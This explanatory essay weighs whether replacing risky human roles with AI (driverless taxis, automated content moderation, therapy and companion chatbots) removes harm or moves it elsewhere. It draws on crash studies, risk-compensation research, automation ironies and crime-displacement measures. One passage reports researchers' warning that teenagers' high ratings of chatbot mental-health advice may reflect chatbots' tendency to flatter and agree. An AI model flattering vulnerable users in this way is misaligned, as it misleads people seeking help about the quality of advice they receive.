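# Does replacing a risky human role with AI remove harm or relocate it?

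## The case for giving harmful jobs to machines

Artificial intelligence now does work in which people used to hurt others or get hurt themselves. Software drives taxis, sorts violent posts on social media, answers people who feel depressed and keeps lonely people company. Supporters often argue that a machine should take over such a role because the reasons people do or suffer harm in it do not apply to a machine. This is the substitution argument, the claim that giving a harmful human role to an AI system reduces total harm.

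Taxis are the simplest case. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a research summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reports that these cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the likely reason is that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention".

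Suppose a passenger books a Waymo across San Francisco instead of taking a bus. The car drives some distance empty to reach the pickup, so the trip adds traffic. A ride-hailing driver also has one fewer potential customer. The Waymo's crash rate per mile may be excellent, but that does not establish whether the trip lowered or raised harm in the city.

### From a missing cause to a lower total

As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

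1. People in a certain role cause harm or suffer it, because of fatigue, drink, trauma, prejudice, abuse or some other human cause.
2. A machine in the same role lacks that cause.
3. Therefore, replacing the people with the machine reduces harm.

The two premises support the claim that harm from that cause, in that role, will stop to the extent that the machine takes over, but not the broader conclusion that total harm will fall.

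In a hypothetical town, taxi drivers injure 100 people a year, 40 of them because the driver was drunk or tired. A driverless fleet takes over every trip, and those 40 injuries disappear. If the fleet injures 15 people in ways that sober, alert drivers hardly ever do, and everything else stays the same, the yearly total falls to 75 and the argument holds. If it injures 50 people in those ways, the total rises to 110. Both of the argument's premises are true in either case. The outcomes differ because of the relocation ratio, the new harm divided by the harm removed from the old role, which can't be worked out from the fact that computers don't drink.

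Removing one cause of harm does not prove that total harm is lower. That also depends on what harm the machine adds, whether the change harms people outside the role, and whether the machine's work replaces the harmful human work or adds to it. The claim that the machine lacks the human fault needs checking too. It holds for drunkenness in a car's software, but a chatbot trained on human writing can reproduce human prejudice.

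### Who gets hurt in each role

The case for driverless cars is mostly about protecting the public, because drivers injure passengers and anyone in the way as well as themselves. When its cars were covering over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The company added that some medical professionals consider such a record a public health breakthrough. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers in the same conditions, so its estimate counts a safety benefit for every mile, including miles that no human would otherwise have driven.

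Content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, look at material that can injure them. The journalist Charles Arthur, quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026), said that human moderators are traumatised by seeing the worst material all the time, whereas AI moderation means "traumatising nobody" but leads people to complain about lost jobs and accountability. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes a more guarded case. Its announcement of new moderation systems (Meta, 2026) lists "repetitive reviews of graphic content" among the tasks better suited to technology, but most of the announcement is about catching scams and making fewer mistakes, and it doesn't mention moderators' health.

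Therapists sometimes harm the people they treat, through bad advice or abuse of trust. But the argument for therapy chatbots (conversational programs built or used to treat or ease mental health problems) leans more on the shortage of therapists. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that four in ten American teenagers with a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health services. It suggests that chatbots may be filling a gap in support, since online help is easy to reach, anonymous and cheap, and a chatbot adds guidance fitted to the person. This is an unusual form of the substitution argument because the harm it starts from is a lack of care, and for many users the chatbot does not replace a human therapist.

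The same reasoning extends to friends and partners, although these roles are not jobs. Friends and partners can be absent, judgmental or abusive. An AI companion, a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant, is available at any hour and cannot hit anyone. This is true of any such chatbot, but it does not show whether the user ends up with more good company or less.

Driverless taxis protect the public from unsafe human driving, while automated moderation protects workers from harmful posts. Counting only the people each machine is meant to protect would bias the result in both cases. A survey of moderators' health would miss users who lose their accounts by mistake, and a count of road injuries would miss drivers who lose their livelihoods.

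### Removal, relocation and the terms for telling them apart

Removal means that total harm falls across everyone affected, not just the people in the replaced role. An office that replaces a glass door with an open archway removes harm if people stop walking into the glass and nobody gets hurt elsewhere instead. Relocation means that harm leaves the replaced role but reappears among other people, in another form or outside the usual statistics. If a town bans lorries from the high street and they take the road past the school instead, accidents fall on the high street but may not fall across the town.

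To tell whether an AI system removes harm or relocates it, we need to know what would have happened without the system. A robotaxi passenger might otherwise have taken a human-driven taxi, caught a bus or not travelled at all. Someone using a therapy chatbot might otherwise have seen a therapist, talked to a friend or had no help, and the alternative probably differs between users of the same chatbot.

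Some evidence suggests how mixed that last baseline is. McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of the 184 chatbot users in their main analysis, 54 (about three in ten) had also talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months. It is hard to tell how much care the others needed, because the question was about advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. They will include people who badly needed treatment and people who were having a bad week.

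Exposure is the amount of activity over which one counts harm, such as miles, users, conversations or decisions. A cook who burns a hand twice a year may be more careful than one who does it once, if the first cooks daily and the second only on Sundays. The choice of unit can change the picture a good deal. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, goes through the California regulator's data for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo drove 18% more miles in the state than in the previous quarter and gave 3% fewer rides. Empty miles, which a taxi drives with no passenger, made up 47.9% of the total. Had the cars kept crashing at a constant rate per mile, crashes per ride would have gone up by about a fifth. (In the event, collisions fell on both measures.)

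A new failure mode is a way of causing harm that was rare or absent when people held the role. An electronic door lock, unlike a brass one, can shut a family out when its battery dies.

### Three routes by which harm can move

Harm can move to new victims, into new failure modes, or into statistics that are less visible than the old ones.

Replacing drivers with AI may have created new victims in Los Angeles. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that the city's ride-hailing drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The timing does not prove that Waymo caused the drop. Crash counts do not include lost income, and it is not obvious how to weigh it against injuries. In content moderation, the new victims would be users. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be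 Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the *Guardian* that AI systems often wrongly remove posts and that users now find it harder to get these mistakes reversed. Meta replied that its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people do.

Chatbots may introduce a new failure mode. Among the young people McBain and colleagues surveyed, 91.7% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice rated it somewhat or very helpful. The researchers warn that these ratings may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree rather than the quality of the advice. Friends flatter too, but the same fault in a popular chatbot can reach millions of people in the same week.

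McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of the young people who had used a chatbot for this kind of advice had told nobody, so no parent or doctor was in a position to notice if the advice was bad. On the roads, the missing information is mileage. US companies must report their driverless cars' crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. IIHS identified 50 crashes of Cruise robotaxis and 10 of Zoox robotaxis that a person would probably have reported to the police, but it could not calculate a crash rate for either company.

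Replacing human drivers can also reveal harm that previously went unreported. According to the institute, human drivers leave around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, whereas robotaxi companies until 2025 had to log even a scraped undercarriage. When reporting differs in this way, a raw crash count makes the machine look worse than it is.

### Full and partial replacement

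How much of the human cause of harm disappears depends on how much of the job the machine takes over. The engineering body SAE International has a standard scale for cars. At Level 2, the car handles steering and speed, but a human driver must stay alert and ready to take over at any moment. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems that anyone can buy. At Level 3, the car can drive without constant supervision in specified conditions, but a person in the driver's seat must step in on request. Such cars are very rare. A Level 4 vehicle, such as a Waymo taxi, drives itself in specified conditions with no human supervising. Level 5, driving without human input under all conditions, does not yet exist.

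Level 4 automation comes close to fully replacing the driver, so the substitution argument fits it well. The argument fits Level 2 badly because a driver who can get tired must still supervise the system. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising leads to attention fatigue and that many drivers trust the system too much, so partial replacement can worsen the weakness that was the reason for bringing in the machine. A good safety record for driverless taxis is therefore not evidence that supervised systems are safe.

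Even at Level 4, some human work remains. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote staff helped cars at 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 such stops for every 100 rides.

Meta also plans to replace its human moderators only partially. People would still make the most critical decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement, and experts would train and evaluate the AI systems. Some of them will presumably still have to view terrible material. Depending on which cases the software passes on, the remaining reviewers might see far less of the worst material, or it might make up a larger share of what they see.

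### How widely people use these systems in late 2026

Driverless taxis are the easiest to count. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) lists 15 US cities where Waymo operated at the end of October 2026. The company gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the 2024 total, and by February 2026 it was giving over 400,000 a week. According to Hubbard, it gave about 357,000 a week in California alone in September. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo says its vehicles had travelled over 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026.

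Driverless cars still cover very few miles compared with human drivers. IIHS compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years, or roughly one driverless mile for every 4,400 human ones. Even if the Waymo cars had had no crashes, the effect would have been hard to detect in those cities' injury totals, so any claim about total harm in that period has to rely on crash rates and assumptions about the baseline.

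AI has taken over a much larger part of the work in content moderation. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported in June that AI did 50% of Meta's content review, according to the company, and that the share would grow by the end of the year. This share doesn't measure how much distress moderators are spared, because a spam post and a video of a killing each count as one review.

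The best figure for therapy, now about a year old, comes from McBain and colleagues, who found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, around 8 million people, had at some time asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Their survey a year earlier, with slightly different wording, found 13.1%. About as many young people, 19.8%, receive counselling from a professional, but the two numbers measure different things, because one question about a bad day counts as chatbot use and fewer than half of the users (42.8%) went back at least monthly. The survey was online and in English, and 58.4% of the people invited completed it.

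Companion use is harder to measure separately because people use the same general chatbots for company and for homework. McBain and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 64% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI chatbot and 28% used one daily. These figures are upper limits on companion use in that age group at the time, and they don't cover adults.

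## Why harm may move: theory and a way to count it

In the hypothetical town with the driverless taxis, the outcome depended on how many people the new fleet injured in ways that sober, alert drivers hardly ever do. Research on the economics of car safety, the regulation of chemicals and drugs, and accidents in power plants and cockpits gives reasons to expect that number to be above zero. Most of this research is older than modern AI. Criminologists similarly worried that crime would move rather than disappear, but when they measured this movement, they found less of it than most people had assumed.

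### Drivers who feel safer

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a stronger windshield, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. The economist Sam Peltzman studied whether these rules had saved lives. His most confident result, which the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes, was that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate".

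Peltzman's explanation, now known as risk compensation, is that drivers trade safety for speed. Driving fast saves time but raises the chance of getting hurt. A belt and a padded dashboard reduce that chance, so drivers take more risk, and part of the harm falls on pedestrians and cyclists, who have no belt. If the extra deaths outside the car equal the lives saved inside it, the relocation ratio is 1. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a longer treatment from the same year, Peltzman (1975) is more guarded about whether drivers behave this way and finds the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

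The claim of full cancellation has not held up well. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited other studies in which seat belts and safer vehicle designs substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, reran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offsetting.

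Seat belt laws allow a more direct test because US states passed them in different years. If belted drivers become reckless, deaths outside the car should rise after a law takes effect. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found no significant sign of this. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced that result and extended the data to 2019. They found that laws letting police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt cut deaths among vehicle occupants by 5 to 9%, and their main estimates showed no rise in deaths among non-occupants. But when they weighted states by population, three of four estimates showed more deaths outside the car after a state replaced a weaker law with this stricter kind.

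Some offsetting may still be hidden in the figures. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that studies based on crash records or controlled tests find that seat belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies of whole states find about 10%. They attribute the gap to methods that ignore drivers' behaviour and leave out every trip that ended without a crash. Part of the gap could also arise because the two kinds of study estimate slightly different things, and because careful drivers may be the first to buckle up. On this evidence, drivers probably offset some of the safety they gain from belts, but far from all of it.

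In a Level 4 vehicle, the person who might have driven faster is a passenger. Maheshri and Winston note that this person still chooses when and where to travel, but no longer how aggressively to drive. Any risk compensation on the road would have to come from other people, such as pedestrians who step out because they trust the car to brake.

### One risk traded for another

Risk compensation needs someone to change their behaviour, but a safety measure can also create a new risk directly. *Risk Versus Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) collects case studies of this in health and environmental policy. In these cases, drugs cure one illness and cause side effects, controls on air pollution leave hazardous solid waste, and a ban on one dangerous chemical brings a riskier substitute onto the market.

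The new risk may fall on the same people or on others. A patient who takes a drug bears both the illness and the side effects, so the patient and the doctor have good reason to compare them. Solid waste from an air filter may end up near people who never breathed the dirty air, and the factory's air-quality readings won't measure it. Automated moderation could produce either pattern. A moderator who loses a distressing job and then can't pay the rent suffers a new harm in place of the old one. A user who loses an account by mistake is also harmed, but was never at risk from the moderator's job.

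A collection of case studies shows that such trades occur but not how often, because people rarely write case studies of safety measures that worked without causing harm elsewhere. A fair count also has to include good side effects, such as when a filter fitted to catch one pollutant also catches another.

### The work that remains

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied industrial plants where computers had taken over most of the control. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but in *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that operators keep the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

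People are bad at both monitoring an automated system and taking over when it fails, for reasons that have little to do with effort. According to the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators' skills also fade while they monitor, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a novice when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

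Bainbridge also noticed that the damage is delayed. The first people to monitor an automated plant rely on their experience of running it by hand, which their successors never acquire. A very reliable system makes this worse by giving operators little practice, so the most successful automation may need the most spending on training. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

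Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. In *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend a pattern from a meta-analysis in which people perform better with a more automated system while it works, but worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, as in "the bigger the tree, the harder the fall". Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning came to doubt such models after a series of experiments, and gave a talk on the subject in 2018, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. Wickens and colleagues accept that the critics found no effect of the degree of automation in complex, realistic settings, but argue that the critics did not properly test what happens when the automation fails.

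The difficulty Bainbridge described is an instance of what human-factors researchers call the substitution myth, the mistaken belief that a machine can take over a task while everything around the task stays the same. This belief underlies the old practice of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" and dividing the work accordingly. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that such lists fail because automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. If software clears the spam from a moderator's queue, for instance, the moderator may lose the dull posts that gave some rest from the terrible ones.

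This is a serious problem for the substitution argument, which depends on removing human faults without changing the rest of the work. But the theory predicts only that the remaining work will change, possibly for the better. Automation transformed the work of airline pilots, for example, and flying became much safer.

### Who takes the blame

Even so, the worst accidents in automated planes can look quite different from the old ones. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the plane switched to a mode that gave the pilots primary control and no longer prevented a stall. Two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in Airbus planes, in which pilots spend more time monitoring than steering. One of them pulled the nose up, the opposite of what a stalling plane needs. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings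 as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people aboard died.

American news reports focused on the pilots. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, uses the case to introduce a term for what happened to them. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to Elish, the nearest human operator in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, and this protects the technology's reputation.

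The rules for approving autopilots encourage blaming the pilot when a handover goes wrong. An autopilot meets its certification standard as long as the pilot gets a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then fails, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly, so only the pilot is left to blame.

Elish finds the same pattern in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that Uber's system disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever the system was driving the car.

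Misplaced blame harms the person who receives it. It can also distort the statistics, because an accident recorded as "human error" isn't counted as harm the machine added.

Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents in which someone was visibly at the controls. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s, public blame went to the manufacturer and its software. The story broke nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already assigned the fault. The machine's display had also shown that no dose had been delivered, so the technicians had no way of knowing otherwise.

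### One flaw in every copy

Tired drivers make their mistakes separately, but the cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software, so a situation that causes one to make a mistake may cause them all to make it. This is correlated error. Engineers have long worried about a version of it called common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards together. Elish describes such a failure in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Every safety system there had at least one duplicate, but someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, which blocked the backup cooling water.

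Correlated faults can make many cars fail on the same day without changing the average number of failures. In an invented example, 1,000 cars each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious fault on any given day. If the faults are independent, about one car fails per day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is around one in ten million. If a single trigger affects every car, all 1,000 fail on one day in 1,000 and none fail on the other days, which is also an average of one failure per day.

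Correlation by itself therefore does not raise the expected number of failures, but it makes a good record over a few months less reassuring, because the conditions that would make many cars fail at once may not have occurred yet. A thousand crashes in one afternoon would also overwhelm the ambulances, so each crash might do more damage than it would have done alone. However, a company can correct a shared flaw in every car with one update, whereas other drivers learn very little from one driver's mistake.

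### What criminologists found when they measured

Critics have used the relocation argument against police for decades, saying that if one street gets better locks or lights, burglars will move to the next. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police, lists five ways crime can move: offenders can change the time, the place, the target, the method or the type of offence.

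Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that had tried to make crime harder to commit, which contained over 570 checks for displacement or its opposite. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks. In 27%, crime fell in places or ways that the project had not targeted, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Movement to another place, the form of displacement people usually have in mind, appeared in 23% of the checks for it, and benefits spread to other places in 37%. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the projects prevented more crime on average than they displaced to nearby areas.

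Guerette's explanation is that crime depends heavily on easy opportunity. A hotel guest who would steal an alarm clock won't look for another hotel if the clocks are bolted down. Offenders also tend not to know exactly where a crackdown ends, so they may avoid the neighbouring streets too.

These percentages need some care. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the studies had weak designs. Guerette adds that some displacement escapes detection because offenders move to another police district or switch to crimes that victims rarely report.

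*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) tested more intensive policing and city services in a large experiment in Bogotá, with much less favourable results. Crime fell modestly on the targeted streets, but much of it seems to have moved nearby, and the results ruled out a total reduction of more than 2%. Property crime moved most easily. The researchers suggest that crimes with a sustained motive are more likely to move than crimes of passion.

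That suggestion may matter more for AI than the 26% figure does. A platform that automates moderation continues to need people to label examples and check the software's decisions, so those people will probably take on some of the exposure to terrible material. Still, the optimistic findings show that one can't assume harm has moved without checking.

To measure movement, Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It compares a protected area P, a neighbouring area N and a comparison area C, before the project (0) and after it (1):

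WDQ = (N₁/C₁ − N₀/C₀) ÷ (P₁/C₁ − P₀/C₀)

Dividing by C removes changes that were happening anyway. If crime in the protected area fell relative to the comparison area, a positive quotient means the neighbours benefited too. A quotient between 0 and −1 means some crime moved, but less than the project prevented. A quotient below −1 means more crime moved than the project prevented.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* works through a project in Lancashire, England. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the protected area and from 178 to 157 next door, while they rose from 308 to 318 in the comparison area. Had the first two areas followed the third, they would have had about 214 and 184 crimes. The project therefore prevented about 104 crimes where it operated and 27 next door, 131 in all. The quotient is 27 divided by 104, or 0.26. (The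 center prints 0.411, which does not follow from its own counts, though either number indicates a spillover of benefit.)

Wheeler (2018), in *New paper*, reports that one cannot calculate confidence intervals for the quotient, and offers a measure based on a difference instead. Any such ratio also becomes erratic when the gain in the denominator is close to zero.

### Adding up the harm

The same idea works for harms that move between jobs and groups of people as well as streets. Total harm is a sum over every affected group g and every type of harm h:

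H = Σ (exposure × rate × severity), for each g and h

The rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, such as per mile or per worker employed, and severity is how bad each event is. The AI system's effect is the difference between H with the system and H for the baseline.

The relocation ratio, R, splits that difference into two parts:

R = new harm created by the replacement ÷ harm removed from the old role

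The net reduction is the harm removed multiplied by (1 − R). At R = 0, the replacement creates no new harm. Between 0 and 1, it creates some new harm, but total harm still falls. At R = 1 the total is unchanged, and above 1 it rises. In the taxi town, 15 new injuries against 40 removed give an R of 0.375, and 50 new injuries give 1.25. R is roughly the criminologists' quotient with its sign reversed, so a spillover of benefit like Lancashire's would make R negative.

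Suppose a platform employs 1,000 moderators, then automates most of their work and keeps 100 of them for the worst material. The software also needs 300 data workers, who label, write or rate material for training or checking AI systems. All the numbers here are invented, including the rates of distress. Actual rates can come only from health studies of real workers.

| Group | People | Rate of serious distress | Cases |
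|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators before automation | 1,000 | 25% | 250 |
| Moderators after automation | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Data workers after automation | 300 | 25% | 75 |

The platform surveys its own moderators and finds 40 cases, down 84% from 250. That figure is correct, but if a contractor employs the data workers, it leaves out their 75 cases. The two groups have 115 cases in total, a fall of 54%. Automation removed 210 cases from the old role and created 75 new ones, so R is 75/210, or about 0.36. Most of the harm has gone, but the platform's survey considerably overstates the improvement.

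The result depends on which groups the table includes. It leaves out the 900 moderators who lost their jobs. If 5% of them became seriously distressed as a result, that would add 45 cases and raise R to 0.57. The result also depends on the baseline. If the 300 data workers would otherwise have been labelling equally grim material for another company, their distress is not new and R falls to 0. Finding out which of these is true for a real system takes a study that follows all the groups and includes a comparison group.

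### Harms that resist adding

The calculation worked because every harm in it was a case of serious distress. If the software also closes 10,000 users' accounts by mistake, someone has to decide how many wrongful closures are as bad as one case of serious distress. At 1,000 closures per case, they count as 10 cases and R rises from 0.36 to 0.40. At 50 per case, they count as 200 cases and R rises to 1.31, which means automation has increased harm overall. The data can't settle which rate is right. It is more honest to report the two harms separately, or to give the rate at which automation switches from reducing harm to increasing it (here about 74 closures per case), than to hide a moral judgement in the severity column.

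The other difficulty is that people care who bears a harm as well as how much of it there is. Guerette calls displacement benign when it moves crime away from children and the elderly, or spreads it thinly over many people who had little of it before. He argues that a project could be worthwhile even if every crime it prevented among vulnerable people happened to someone less vulnerable instead. R would then be 1, which means no improvement under the formula. Guerette also warns that deliberately moving crime onto other people raises ethical problems, whatever the total.

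The invented platform has this kind of problem. Total distress fell by more than half, but the risk of serious distress for a moderator who kept the job rose from 25% to 40%.

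## Crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers

The crash rates of driverless taxis provide the strongest evidence so far that replacing people with an AI system can remove harm. They come from real data, unlike the distress rates on the imaginary platform.

### How 1,692 reports became 64 crashes

Robotaxi companies have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, since 2021. Human drivers report far fewer of their minor crashes, so the two sets of records aren't directly comparable.

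*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full study behind the IIHS summary, dealt with this by discarding robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported. It began with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Two companies often had to report the same crash, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. Of these, 239 happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. Excluding these and two more with too little detail to judge left 736.

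The researchers read the company's description of each of the 736 incidents and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a famous name. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and kept both groups. Waymo cars were in 89 of these 159 crashes, and in 64 of those 89 the Waymo car had no human driver.

Waymo's cars had 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. For crashes that injured someone, Waymo's rate was 81% lower, at 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49 for human drivers. Waymo's injury rate is based on only 14 crashes, and the outcome of seven others was unknown. If all seven had caused injuries,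 Waymo's rate would still have been about 72% lower.

Filtering the crashes changes the comparison a great deal. Before filtering, there were 372 driverless Waymo crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. If the researchers had kept only the crashes they were sure about, there would have been 25, and Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human rate.

As a check, the researchers looked at how often the reports mentioned police involvement. The share was 68% for the "yes" crashes, 42% for the "maybe" crashes and 16% for the rest, so their judgments did correlate with police involvement. They take these shares as a sign that they counted too many crashes rather than too few. But they discarded so many crashes that the shares imply police were involved in about 180 of the 736, slightly more than the 159 they kept. Correcting for this would leave most of Waymo's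 advantage intact.

### Why the cities differ

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

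The Austin result, which IIHS gives in its summary as 4% higher than the human rate, means very little because it is based on two crashes. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

San Francisco's weak result is harder to dismiss because it rests on 25 crashes. But Waymo's rate of injury crashes there was 76% lower than human drivers', so the weak result comes mostly from minor crashes. Police in the area may record fewer of those than police elsewhere. Someone was hurt in 53% of the human drivers' police-reported crashes there, against 29% in Phoenix. Waymo (2025) also warns in its release notes that police-reported crash rates in California are difficult to compare with those elsewhere. The human figure for San Francisco also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city, where the streets are busier.

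The same reasoning suggests that the Phoenix result may overstate how well Waymo compares with human drivers. Arizona drivers had to report crashes that did at least $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the human crash rate in Arizona probably includes more minor crashes.

### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo's researchers deal with the reporting gap differently. They focus on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, which are hard to overlook, and they raise the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes.

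Waymo calculates its human benchmark by dividing police-reported passenger-vehicle crashes by the miles those vehicles drove, counting only the types of road its cars use and excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more common per mile in dense districts. Finally, it adds the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police. Without that last step, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74% below the benchmark instead of 82%.

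A fair comparison of robotaxis with human drivers uses crashed cars per mile rather than crashes per mile. When two ordinary cars collide, that is one crash but two crashed cars, and both cars' miles count towards the human total, but when a robotaxi collides with an ordinary car, only the robotaxi's miles count towards the fleet's total. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed cars. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the first figure makes it look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

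*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study using this method, covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The researchers sorted crashes into 11 types, partly to check whether any type was more common than with human drivers even if the overall rate was lower. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent than the human benchmark. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also less frequent by statistically significant margins, and no crash type was significantly more frequent.

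The current figures cover 271.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars through June 2026. The cars were in about 183 injury crashes over that distance. According to Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have been in about 1,024.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
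| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Waymo reports an 82% overall reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as the 81% in the IIHS study. Its crash rates for its own cars and for the human benchmark are both about two and a half times the IIHS figures. The agreement on the reduction is reassuring because the two teams used different criteria for which crashes to count.

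### Did the danger move outside the car?

If driverless cars shifted danger onto people outside the car, as Peltzman thought seat belts did, crashes with pedestrians and cyclists would rise, or at least fall much less than other crashes.

The IIHS data include too few crashes to show whether Waymo's cars crash with pedestrians and cyclists more or less often than human drivers do. Waymo had one crash with a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had about four, and three with cyclists, where human drivers would have had two or three. Its cyclist crash rate was 19% higher than the human rate, but the confidence interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high.

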